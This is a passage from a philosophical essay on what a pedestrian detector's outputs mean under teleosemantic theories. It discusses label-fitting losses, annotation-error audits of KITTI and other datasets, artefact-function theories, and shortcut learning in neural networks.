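The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The average loss is therefore lowest when p = q. In other words, the best possible output is the probability of the *label*, given the image, in the training data. (A real network won't reach this minimum exactly for every image, because the same weights have to serve them all.)

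Now suppose the group is 100 crops of shop mannequins, and annotators labelled 70 of them "pedestrian". The output with the lowest average loss is 0.7, at about 0.61. An output of 0.01 would be much nearer the truth, since none of the crops shows a person, but its average loss would be about 3.23. The updates would therefore move the network away from the truth and towards the annotators' labels. If the detector sends PEDESTRIAN whenever p is above 0.5, it will send it for every mannequin.

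The discrepancy remains if the group also includes 100 crops of real people that look the same as the mannequins. Suppose annotators labelled 95 of the added crops "pedestrian". Then 165 of the 200 crops have that label, and the best output is 0.825. If the annotators had made no mistakes, it would be 0.5, because only half of the crops show a person. So the loss rewards agreement with labels, and it rewards responding to people only to the extent that people led annotators to write "pedestrian".

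Does it follow that PEDESTRIAN means "an annotator would call this a pedestrian"? Philosophers have had much the same argument about language models. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a teleosemanticist would have to show that the models have functions directed at particular things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from ultimate functions it serves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

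The clearest case in the 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* is fine-tuning, the further training of a model that can already produce fluent text. Judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Internal states survive this process because they carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers. A model can have such states even if some of its answers are made up. By analogy, a detector would have the proximate function of matching labels and the ultimate function of detecting people.

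*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues instead that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards the *beliefs* that people express in text and annotations, and not towards the world. On this view, an output of 0.7 for the mannequins would be correct, since annotators labelled 70 of the 100 crops "pedestrian".

Labels are the last link in the causal chain before a weight update, but that doesn't make them the content. One could argue that they are the content because people make no difference to training once the pictures and labels are fixed. If every person in the training pictures had been a perfect mannequin, with the same pixels and labels, every weight update would have been the same. However, the last link in a causal chain always has this property. Once we know what happened in an ancestral frog's gut, it makes no further difference whether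 a fly caused it, yet hardly anyone concludes that the frog's signal is about its gut.

The view that training directs representations only towards human beliefs is also less plausible for a detector than for a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been in contact with it, because they learned of it from others. A detector depends less on others, because light from the people it detects reaches its camera directly and annotators supply only its standard of correctness.

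Where annotators are mostly right, it is reasonable to say that training used labels to select the detector for responding to people, since most of the "pedestrian" labels exist because of people. This explanation fails for the mannequins, and the more systematic the wrong labels are, the less it explains overall.

### What the hidden layers mean

In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) developed a theory for neural networks that sort samples into categories after supervised training. He took the meaning of the outputs for granted, since people interpret each output unit as standing for a category, and this interpretation is needed during training to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. He asked how the hidden layers, those between input and output, could acquire content of their own.

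Shea's method is to stop the training, present the samples again and record how active each unit in a hidden layer is. If the layer has 50 units, each sample becomes a point in a 50-dimensional space. He proposes that clusters of nearby points, rather than single units, have content. Closeness matters because the next layer tends to treat nearby points alike.

Trained networks often classify new samples correctly, which is the reason for attributing content to them. If a new sample falls into an old cluster because it shares a task-relevant property with the training samples there, the cluster represents that property. One of his examples is NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to sort its inputs into speech sounds. Its hidden layer separated vowels from consonants before the output layer sorted them into finer categories.

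A new sample can also fall into a cluster without having the shared property, and then the hidden layer misrepresents it. If one cluster in a pedestrian detector grouped image crops containing legs, a pair of thin posts that landed there would count as misrepresented as legs, even if later layers corrected the mistake and the detector reported no pedestrian. Engineers can therefore look for errors in the hidden layer as well as in the output. But the theory doesn't explain what PEDESTRIAN means, because it assumes that people have already settled that.

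Other networks learn without anyone assigning categories to their outputs. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* describes a talk in which the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies teleosemantics to one of them, Word2Vec. This 2013 algorithm turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings seem to reflect what words mean, although nobody can tell what a word means by looking at its numbers. Mallory chose a simple system partly to show how the theory might apply to neural networks in general, including how far people's intentions determine an artefact's function.

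Word2Vec learns by predicting which words occur near one another. If we apply Millikan's method to it, the consumer during training is the part of the network that uses a word's embedding to make these predictions. Predictions about the neighbours of "dog" succeed when the embedding matches the way people use the word, so its content would concern which words occur near "dog", not dogs themselves. If a company later uses the same embeddings in a program that sorts customers' complaints, that program is a new consumer with a different task, but it had no part in producing the embeddings.

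### Features that are older than the task

Engineers build many perception modules in two stages. They start with a network that has already learned from a huge collection of pictures without task labels, for example by filling in hidden patches, which is called pretraining. They then add a small detection part and train it on labelled crops. The features produced by pretraining existed before any training to detect pedestrians.

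The 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that pretraining alone can sometimes give such features a function that concerns things in the world. A language model could predict text by memorizing word sequences or by tracking the situations they describe. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking situations needs fewer parameters, and training should favour it. The same reasoning might apply to pictures, since a state that tracks human bodies would help a model fill in a hidden leg.

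The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network also played equally well in the quarter of the game's possibilities that they had left out of its training.

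The state of an Othello board strictly determines which moves are legal, while a person's presence in a street scene only loosely constrains the pixels in a hidden patch. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post about the published paper, say that their argument from pretraining is most plausible in formally constrained domains. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the features of pretrained language models represent only which things tend to occur together. Showing that a network's states are arranged like the things in some part of the world wouldn't refute this, because a match in structure alone doesn't make the states about those things, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues.

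The effect of supervised training on pretrained features depends on whether the engineers keep changing the pretrained weights. If they update the whole network on labelled crops, training preserves the old features where they help to match the labels and changes them where they don't. It can then give those features a function in detecting people, as it would in a network trained from scratch.

If the engineers freeze the pretrained part, the detection part learns to use its features, but the features don't change to suit the detection part. Similarly, someone might learn to tell from the barking of a neighbour's dog that the postman has arrived, even though the dog doesn't bark in order to tell them. On Millikan's account, this arrangement doesn't look like the cooperation that a representation needs. But if the engineers tried five pretrained networks and kept the one that gave the best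 detector, they still selected its features along with the rest.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that we stop deriving functions from training. On its account, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a component's function is whatever it does to contribute to that purpose. The component's history doesn't matter, and nobody needs to know how it works. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these plates, but the paper contends that forming them was still the minerals' function. This is its reply to Hurshman (2024), who argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers' intentions because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about those parts.

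On this account, frozen features have a function as soon as the detector is in use. The account may be less helpful for determining exactly what that function is. If a frozen feature responds to human shapes, and so helps the detector find people, we still have to choose between Millikan's and Neander's kinds of content.

### Detectors that accept any phrase

An open-vocabulary detector marks the parts of a picture that fit a phrase the user types, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of categories. These detectors build on models that learn from pictures and their captions. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, such a model can learn by predicting whether a picture and a text belong together. It ends up encoding pictures and captions with related content as similar lists of numbers.

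Suppose someone types "person on an electric scooter", a label that no crop in the detector's training had. Then no weight update or validation score ever favoured this output. Does the output have a function?

On Millikan's theory, training can count as selecting a network for a function. Training favoured a mechanism for marking whatever fits a phrase, and a new output derives its function from the mechanism and the phrase together. A honeybee's dance at a new angle is a similar case. If the phrase is "person on an electric scooter", the output would then mean that there is such a person at the marked place. The phrase contributes part of this content, and it gets its own meaning from the people who speak the language. Caption writers have the same role as annotators in ordinary supervised training. If they often described mannequins as people, training rewarded the mechanism for marking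 mannequins as people.

In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested another way for a model to acquire functions while it is being used. Large language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and some researchers have found that this works much like gradient descent, although the weights don't change and what the model learned disappears afterwards. This might apply to a detector that received several marked pictures along with the phrase. A detector given only the phrase gets no examples or feedback, so the derived function is a better explanation.

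### Systems trained from camera to action

Some recent systems have no separate detector and learn to produce movements from camera images. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss "vision language action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from a mixture of images, language, the robot's bodily states, recorded movements and descriptions of tasks. They think training selects some of these models' internal states for helping to choose actions "that make the world come out a certain way". They don't think a camera or a robot body is enough to give a model content about the world. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model doesn't gain such content merely because another subsystem carries out its commands.

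A car could work the same way, with one network that receives pictures and controls the brakes. This would remove Millikan's difficulty about the missing planner, because training would shape together the parts that perceive and the parts that act.

However, it matters what the training rewards. If the loss compares the network's actions with recordings of human drivers, it rewards agreement with those drivers, just as the detector's loss rewards agreement with annotators. Suppose the driver braked in 30 of 100 recordings that look the same. If the network outputs a probability of braking and the loss is cross-entropy, the output that minimizes the loss is 0.3, whether or not a person was ahead. Whether anyone was hurt affects the weight update only through what the drivers did.

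Shea's remarks on imitation suggest how such a network could still have a function that concerns people. When someone picks up a habit just by watching others, feedback hasn't stabilized it in that person, but may have stabilized it earlier in the people they copied. Human drivers brake for pedestrians because they have learned, from experience or from others, what happens if they don't. The function of the network's braking would then come from the drivers' history as well as from its own training.

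Engineers can also train a network by trial and error, penalizing it whenever the car hits someone. This fits Shea's definition far better than supervised training does, because the network's own actions lead to outcomes that change what it does next. The training has to happen mostly in a simulator, where the penalties are for hitting simulated figures. The connection with real people therefore depends on why the engineers built the simulator and how they test the network afterwards.

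It is also harder to identify what has content in these systems. In the simple car, one component sent the message PEDESTRIAN to another, but a network that goes straight from pictures to braking may contain no such message. One candidate is a cluster of internal activity, as in Shea's early theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that systems with several components may need a theory that allows each component to acquire content through its own history. Before assuming that "the symbol is true", a verifier would have to find a state inside the network that plays the role of the symbol.

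## Who fixes the function when labels, designers and users disagree?

Training, validation and release can each give a detector a function, but they involve different people, who may want different things. Annotators follow a labelling guide, designers have a purpose in mind, and customers keep using a product for their own reasons.

A real labelling rule shows how labels, designers and users can disagree. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people recheck the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of street pictures. For each marked figure, 11 people answered whether it was a real human and 11 answered what it was doing, with options that included walking, running or standing; riding or driving a vehicle; and sitting or lying down. They multiplied the share of "real human" answers by the share of "walking, running or standing"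 answers and used the result as the probability that the figure was a pedestrian.

A woman crossing the road in a wheelchair probably doesn't count as a pedestrian under this rule. If everyone saw that she was human but 9 of 11 people said she was sitting, her probability of being a pedestrian would be 1 × 2/11, or about 0.18.

The researchers wrote the rule to check a dataset. Suppose, though, that a manufacturer trains its car's detector on labels that follow the rule. The designers want the car to stop for anyone in the road, and none of them has thought about wheelchairs. Many of the cars go to a rural taxi company, where the detector also happens to send PEDESTRIAN for sheep. The company keeps renewing its licence for the software because the cars hit neither people nor sheep.

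The detector outputs PEDESTRIAN for the woman in the wheelchair, and the car stops. If the labelling rule fixes the detector's function, the symbol means that a standing, walking or running human is there, so the output is false even though the car did what everyone wanted. If the designers' intention fixes the function, the output is true. If the taxi company's use fixes it, the output is true, and it would also be true if a sheep had triggered it.

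### What makers intend and what keeps a product in use

The most familiar view is that an artefact is for whatever its maker intended. This view explains how a new artefact can have a function before it has performed it. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, points out that the first zip was already for fastening clothes, although no zip had done so before. An amulet can even be for warding off the evil eye, although no amulet has ever done so. Similarly, a new detector could be for finding people in fog on the day of its release, even if it is very bad at it.

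Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects the view for two reasons. One is that intentions are in the maker's head, and putting them in an object would take something like magic. This isn't persuasive, because a history of selection isn't inside the object either. A birthday present can be for someone without containing the giver's thoughts.

Her better reason is that makers can be wrong about what their products are for. Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as an office and educational tool, and for years he resisted its use for music. Car makers put in a socket for lighting cigarettes, and it now mostly powers portable devices. Artiga adds that a totem pole may have the function of strengthening a group's identity even though nobody in the group intends this.

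But an artefact's function can't simply be whatever people do with it. Eaton scrapes burnt food off pans with one of her forks, but the fork is still for eating with. Paper clips are for holding papers together, yet according to a survey she cites, only one in ten ever does.

Eaton extends the idea of selected function to artefacts. People choose the variants that serve their needs best, and makers copy those variants with small changes. An artefact's function is what earlier items of its kind did that led people to select and reproduce them. Her example of how a function can shift is the basset hound, whose long ears helped it to track game by trapping scent. Few people in the United States hunt with these dogs now, and breeders keep the ears long because owners find them cute, so the ears now have a different function.

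On this theory, the taxi company's reliance on the detector to avoid sheep matters only if it helps explain why the manufacturer keeps copying this version of the software. If the company is one small customer among thousands, avoiding sheep is probably not the detector's function, just as scraping pans is not the fork's function.

Artiga thinks that selection can't be the whole story, because it would leave the first zip without a function. He also doubts that artefacts need competitors. His umbrella would have the same function, he thinks, if no other model had ever existed. His own theory combines intention and reproduction. An effect is a *paradigm* case of artefact function if it meets two conditions:

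- people have reproduced things of this type partly because they had this effect, and
- someone with control over the thing designs, produces or intends to use it for this effect.

An effect that meets only one of the two conditions is a marginal function, and an effect that meets neither isn't a function at all. The intentions of designers, producers and users all count, but only if those people have some control over the object. Artiga, for example, can't give the Eiffel Tower the function of a bird's nest just by deciding so, because he has no control over it.

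Stopping for people is a paradigm function of the detector and its planner, whereas finding people in fog would be a marginal one on the day of release. Stopping for sheep might also be a paradigm function, since the taxi company intends it and controls the cars, and the manufacturer may copy the software partly because of it. If so, the detector has two paradigm functions, and the theory provides no way to decide whether its output means "a person is there" or "a person or a sheep is there". A theory of function can allow this, but a theory of content that relies on it would need something more to settle what the output means.

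However, ignoring people in wheelchairs meets neither condition, because nobody intended the detector to do this and nobody keeps it for that reason. If the labelling rule fixes the function, it must do so in some other way. The obvious possibility is that the detector inherits its function from the process that made it.

### Functions that a new thing inherits

Millikan's notion of a derived function covers things too new to have been selected themselves. Her standard example is the chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching the colour of whatever the animal is sitting on. On a particular leaf, the skin is therefore supposed to produce a particular pattern of green and brown. That exact pattern may never have appeared on a chameleon before, but it still has the function of hiding the animal, which it derives from the skin.

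Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, gives a condition under which a product has a derived function. Suppose a producer performs one function, F2, by first performing another, F1. The chameleon's skin, for example, hides the animal (F2) by producing a matching colour (F1). The product then has F2 as a derived function if the producer made it in at least roughly the way that explains how the producer has performed F1 in the past.

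Garson finds derived functions inelegant, because Millikan first denies functions to things without their own selection history and then restores them with a further distinction. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the original theory. If the function of a chameleon's skin is to match whatever is beneath it, then saying that the skin is supposed to turn green on a green leaf just describes that function in a particular case.

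The reply seems right, but it means that a derived function is only as clear as its producer's function. The detector has two plausible producers, the training program and the designers. The training program's function is to produce a network that fits whatever labels it receives, much as the skin matches whatever is beneath it. Given these labels, it is supposed to produce a network that leaves out people in wheelchairs. If the producer is instead the designers, the detector would be for finding anyone in the road, because Millikan holds that a maker's intention has the function of bringing about what the maker intends, and that a new tool derives its function from this intention.

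Roloff's condition suggests how to reconcile the two. The engineers run the training program to get a detector that finds people, so finding people goes beyond fitting the labels, just as hiding goes beyond matching the leaf. The detector then derives the function of finding people, and the labelling rule was a fault in its production. Such a fault needn't remove the function, because production only has to approximate how it worked in the past, to "some undefined degree". It is therefore unclear how bad a labelling rule could be before the detector no longer had this function. A rule that leaves out wheelchairs is probably close enough, but a rule that leaves out everyone except cyclists may not be.

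The verdict would change if the designers had left out wheelchairs on purpose. KITTI's original labels have separate classes for pedestrians, sitting people and cyclists. If the planner brakes for all of these classes, a narrow meaning for PEDESTRIAN does no harm, and the labelling rule implements the designers' intention. So we have to know why a labelling rule exists before we can say that it conflicts with the designers' intention.

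Shea's account brings in the designers more directly, since design alone can give a system what he calls a task function. He imagines a robot that reliably reaches a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, a behavior that feedback could not reinforce.

He also allows people to fix content directly, without any task function. A database entry, for example, may represent whatever its programmer intends. In a car, the programmer's intention and the task function could conflict. A programmer might intend PEDESTRIAN to mean "an upright human" while building a system whose task is to avoid hitting anybody. An appeal to "the designers' intention" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to what they intend the symbol to mean or what they intend the car to do.

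### How often labels are wrong, and by what standard

The wheelchair case is invented, but labels often differ from what a careful observer would say. The 2025 audit by Penquitt and colleagues covered 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels and, at its default settings, found 384 errors. In 228 cases a pedestrian had no label, and in 156 the original box around the pedestrian overlapped too little with the new one.

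These numbers depend heavily on which figures in the images are counted. The researchers found 206 errors when they left out very small figures, figures in regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care", and figures with a pedestrian probability below 0.8. They found 862 when they included every figure with a probability of at least 0.5. The share of pedestrians with a missing or badly placed label was therefore between 18 and 49 per cent.

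*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger audit that relabelled pictures from four standard datasets. Paid annotators marked everything that might belong to a class, then drew boxes around it, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts also searched 600 random pictures from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) for visible objects without a label, to estimate how much the old and new labels had missed.

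| Dataset | Pictures | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Street scenes | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | Everyday scenes | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | Everyday scenes | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | Street scenes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The annotators' most common error was leaving out objects, especially ones that were small, partly hidden or in a crowd. Labels with the wrong class were much rarer, making up 1.4 to 3.9 per cent of the original labels.

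KITTI's figure is so high partly because the experts also counted objects in the "don't care" regions, where the dataset's makers had chosen not to label individual objects. By the makers' rule, those omissions weren't errors. The figure also depends on the thresholds for size and probability. If we count everything that was more likely than not to be a real object, the missing labels in KITTI amount to 57.4 per cent of the number of original labels. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8 of being real, they amount to 2.4 per cent. We can't state an error rate for labels without first deciding what the labels were supposed to cover.

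Networks seem to learn these labelling habits. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, a measure out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more labelled objects, places boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 against those labels but only 26.7 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the new labels, probably because some detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects that had not been labelled. Differences in how annotators drew the boxes may explain part of YOLOv8-L's drop, but the network also seems to have learned KITTI's labelling conventions.

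Whether a network is right or wrong when it reproduces a systematic labelling error depends on what fixes its function. In an earlier example, annotators labelled 70 of 100 mannequins "pedestrian", and the network learned to send PEDESTRIAN for all of them. If the labelling rule required a real human, the annotators broke it, so the labels and the rule are separate candidates for what fixes the function. The table gives the verdict on a PEDESTRIAN output in each of three situations.

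| What fixes the function | Woman in a wheelchair | Mannequin | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels themselves | False | True | False |
| The labelling rule | False | False | False |
| The designers' intention | True | False | False |
| The taxi company's continued use | True | False | True |

The network is right about the mannequins only if the labels themselves fix its function. But then annotators could never mislead a detector, because it would be supposed to output whatever they wrote. An audit could show that two groups of annotators had taught different things, but not that either group had taught the wrong thing. The causal theory has a similar problem, because on that theory whatever sets off a symbol is part of its meaning.

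The labelling rule is a better standard because annotators can break it, but it doesn't allow for a mistake in the rule itself. The designers' intention allows for both kinds of mistake, which is a good reason to prefer it when a detector is new. Once a detector has been in service for some time, people's reasons for keeping it can show that the designers were also mistaken about its function, as Edison was about the phonograph's.

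### Does it matter if the meaning is borrowed?

If the designers' intention gives PEDESTRIAN its meaning, the account has the circularity that teleosemanticists wanted to avoid. Shea acknowledges that design functions fail his criteria for naturalism.

Eaton's theory may face this problem too, since customers choose products because of what they want and believe. But their thoughts needn't be about the detector. A father who returns a car because it nearly hit his daughter may never have heard of detectors, but his choice can still help explain why the manufacturer copies one version of the detector and drops another. So selection by customers can give the symbol a content that nobody had in mind for it, though this still requires customers with minds.

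The circularity is harmless to someone who only wants to know what a detector's output means, but teleosemantics then adds less. If the designers had a clear, shared intention, we could ask them what the output means. The theory is more useful where the designers disagreed or never considered the case, as with the wheelchair.

Some philosophers think a machine can have only *derived* intentionality, meaning that comes from how people understand or use it, and not the *original* intentionality of thoughts. An encyclopedia is about many things, but only because people wrote it to inform readers, and turning it into a program that answers questions doesn't seem to change this. John Searle holds this view of computers, and Fodor agreed about simple artefacts. Daniel Dennett offered what he considered an easy case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor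 replied that the case was irrelevant because the machine's states had no meaning of their own.

Dennett replies that our own meaning is derived too. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to hibernate until the 25th century and builds a robot to protect her body. Since nobody will be there to guide it, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, some of which may go against her interests. On Searle's view, its states still have only derived meaning, because she built it for her own purposes. But Richard Dawkins similarly describes people as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. If being built for a purpose makes the robot's meaning derived, ours must be derived as well.

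A defender of original intentionality can answer that genes have no thoughts, so we have nobody to borrow our intentionality from. Dennett agrees that natural selection involves no representation, and concludes that things can have purposes without a mind to give them those purposes. But he also accepts that where two accounts of a thing's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct, and this would apply to our own thoughts. Many of his opponents reject this consequence.

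This disagreement matters much less for detectors than for people. Both sides can accept that the purposes of designers and users determine which of a machine's states are mistakes, and neither expects a deeper fact to settle the question when those purposes conflict.

Dretske took a position in between. He thought that an artefact can't have original meaning when it is created but can acquire it by learning from its surroundings. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when the meaning is still forming, and the time afterwards, when errors are possible. He thought any such line would be arbitrary because nothing clearly marks the end of learning. For many neural networks, learning does have a clear end, when the engineers stop training and freeze the weights, so the objection is weaker for a detector than for an animal. But people chose the detector's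 training pictures and wrote the labels, so supervised training alone would hardly give it the independence from human purposes that Dretske was looking for.

### When a detector moves

Dennett also used his vending machine to ask when an artefact's function changes. The machine accepts American quarters, and occasionally a metal disc that resembles one. Accepting the disc counts as a mistake only because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters. Standard vending machines also couldn't distinguish quarters from some Panamanian quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock. If the machine is shipped to Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa becomes correct and accepting a quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

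According to Dennett, who follows Millikan here, when the machine's function changes depends on why it is in Panama. If the local soft-drink company chose it for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, it is right about the first one it accepts, however many quarters it accepted before. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and it acquires the new function only when somebody notices that it is useful and starts using it.

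Moving a detector to a new city needn't change its function. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling its cars somewhere much colder, where people wear long hooded coats, and the detector misses more pedestrians. The planner still brakes to avoid hitting people, so PEDESTRIAN still means that a person is there, and the additional misses are failures to perform the same function. Similarly, Dennett's machine would keep its function if it were moved to an American town with more metal discs in circulation, even if it mistook more of them for quarters.

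A new task can change what the output means. Suppose a factory that makes shop mannequins buys the detector to count them on a conveyor belt. The network's weights are the same, but its output now goes to a program that adds one to a total instead of to the car's planner. PEDESTRIAN, which was false when a mannequin triggered it in the car, is now true of a mannequin and false of a worker who leans over the belt.

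The theories disagree about when this change happens. By Dennett's reasoning, it happens as soon as the factory chooses the detector for its ability to recognise mannequins. On Artiga's theory, counting mannequins is a marginal function from the day of installation, because an engineer with control over the detector intends it. It could become a paradigm function if the manufacturer started copying the detector for other factories. For Eaton, a single installation may be like one person's habit of cleaning pans with a fork, so the function would change only when people selected and reproduced the detector for its new job. The output triggered by the worker on the first day could therefore be false by Dennett's reasoning and true on Eaton's theory.

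The change is harder to date in the taxi company's cars, because nobody chose the detector for sheep. The drivers noticed that the cars stopped for sheep, but at first this was a lucky side effect, like a belt buckle stopping a bullet. It became more than that when the company renewed its licence partly because the cars stopped for sheep, and more still if the manufacturer then kept this version instead of a newer one that ignored them. None of the theories gives an exact date. The manufacturer could set one by testing the detector on sheep and releasing it for rural use. From then on, missing a sheep would be a failure.

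## What does an output mean if training rewarded the wrong feature?

A detector can do well in development by responding to a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the detector's labellers, designers and users had in mind.

Suppose engineers train a pedestrian detector on 1,000 street pictures. Of the 500 that show a pedestrian, 475 also show a marked crossing. Of the 500 that do not, 25 show a crossing. A network that ignored people and reported a pedestrian wherever there was a crossing would be right about 475 pictures in each group, or 95 per cent. Now suppose the engineers test it in a town where half of the pictures in each group show a crossing. It would be right about 50 per cent of them, which is no better than chance.

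The training loss would look good too. If the network can detect only crossings, its lowest possible average cross-entropy is about 0.20, which it reaches by outputting 0.95 at crossings and 0.05 elsewhere. Always outputting 0.5 would give 0.69. In the second town, the same network's average loss would be about 1.52, because its outputs would still be close to 0 or 1 but would be wrong half the time.

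About three quarters of the 0.20 comes from the 50 exceptions, so further training would tend to make the network look for people as well. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models this kind of competition between features by treating training samples as players that can use different features to guide training. In its simplified version, one part of the network identifies the shortcut feature, another part identifies the feature the designers wanted, and samples with different strategies train different parts. Presumably the 50 exceptions would train the part that identifies people.

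If pedestrians and crossings had appeared only together in the training pictures, "person" and "crossing" would give the same answer for every picture, so the loss would be the same whichever feature the network used. What it learned would depend on other things, such as its starting weights and which feature was easier to pick up.

### Properties that always occur together

Fodor raised this sort of problem for teleosemantics in 1990. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he assumed for the sake of argument that all the flies around a frog are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are then equally adaptive, so we can describe the frog's detection mechanism as having either function. But if content depends on which description we choose, the theory hasn't explained content in natural terms. This is called the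 problem of functional indeterminacy. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book about the content of AI systems, restates it as a standard worry about teleosemantics.

Fodor's assumption is unrealistic for a frog, but engineers could make it true of a training set just by choosing the wrong streets to photograph. This comparison extrapolates from his case, though the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* comes close to making it. The dialogue applies the disjunction problem to an image classifier that mistakes a raccoon for a cat, and recommends that researchers find out what training optimized an internal state for, since looking at what the state responds to isn't enough. That is good advice when training favoured cats over raccoons, but it is less helpful when "person" and "crossing" did equally well in every picture.

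Some candidates for the feature that training rewarded are too artificial to worry about. Artiga notes that Fodor sometimes used properties like "being a mosquito or a pellet", although no pellets occurred while the relevant mechanism was evolving, and could equally have used "a mosquito or a flying pig". Similarly, "a pedestrian or a flying pig" fits all 1,000 labels. Artiga agrees with the philosopher Kim Sterelny that ruling out such properties is a general problem for philosophy that a theory of content cannot fairly be expected to solve. Crossings are a more serious rival because they were in the pictures and the network may respond to them.

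### What PEDESTRIAN means at an empty crossing

Suppose the network has learned the crossing rule, and the detector outputs PEDESTRIAN as the car approaches a crossing with nobody on it. The output could be false because it means "a person is there", or true because it means "a crossing is there". It could also be indeterminate which of these it means, in which case the output is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

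On Neander's theory, the output is true, because selection can't favour a sensitivity that never existed. This network outputs the same symbol whether or not anyone is there. If its earlier versions didn't respond to people either, training can't have favoured a response to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reasoning works whether or not the two properties always coincide.

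Her clause about nearer and more distant causes doesn't help to make the symbol about people, because it only determines which link in a single causal chain the symbol is about, and a pedestrian doesn't cause the stripes on the road.

On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the output is false, as it was at the cardboard cutout, provided that the planner has a record of braking for people. Millikan also requires the producer to be sensitive to something that carries information about the content. The producer meets this requirement, at least on a loose notion of information, because a crossing made a person 95 per cent likely.

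This verdict follows from both theories even without the exceptions. If every pedestrian the car met had been at a crossing, braking would still have saved someone who stepped out elsewhere, but braking at an empty crossing would have saved nobody. Similarly, the annotators were looking for people, and would have written "pedestrian" for anyone they saw away from a crossing. The loss is the same for both rules, but the presence of people explains better than the presence of crossings why the outputs were useful, or why they matched the labels.

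The output is also false on Shea's theory, because the symbol's correlation with crossings explains the car's success only indirectly, through people's tendency to be at crossings. His rough test gives the same result, since the symbol already correlates perfectly with crossings and scores 95 per cent, whereas a perfect correlation with people would raise the score to 100. If people and crossings always coincided, this test would give no answer, but the correlation with crossings would still explain the car's success only indirectly.

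Dretske's strict notion of indication has an odd consequence here. In the original pictures PEDESTRIAN made a person only 95 per cent likely, not certain. It therefore indicated crossings and never people, and its function could only be to indicate crossings. If everyone had been at a crossing, it would have indicated both, and its content would be undetermined. So a training set with fewer exceptions would make the meaning less clear. (One could avoid this by counting "crossings are occupied" as a background condition, but that seems to assume the answer.)

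Goldstein and Levinstein's account also leaves the content undetermined. They say that the function of a configuration of weights is determined by its role in minimizing the loss. When people and crossings always coincide in the training data, "responding to people" and "responding to crossings" describe that role equally well.

One could try to remove the indeterminacy by including in the content every feature that helped, as Agar does for the frog, so that PEDESTRIAN means "a person at a crossing". Artiga objects that this assigns determinate contents that neither science nor common sense supports. He adds, borrowing an example from Neander, that a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would also avoid indeterminacy.

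Others accept the indeterminacy. The philosopher Karl Bergman regards it, in the frog's case, as more like vagueness than a radical failure of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as an attraction of his view that it explains why theorists can't agree about the frog. Indeterminacy is harder to accept in a detector, because the two candidate contents agree in every training picture and differ only in new situations like the empty crossing, where a tester needs a verdict.

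The "person" verdict seems the best of the three once a car has a record of use, because it explains why anyone kept the braking system. But the symbol would then mean "person" although nothing in the network responds to people, and anyone who relied on that meaning would predict the detector's behaviour badly.

### Shortcuts in real networks

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. It pointed to related issues in comparative psychology and education, and suggested that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones.

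Researchers usually study shortcuts as in the crossing example. According to *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), they build a training set in which the label is strongly associated with an irrelevant attribute, then test the network on pictures without that association. The paper adds that real shortcuts can arise from how people collected or annotated the data.

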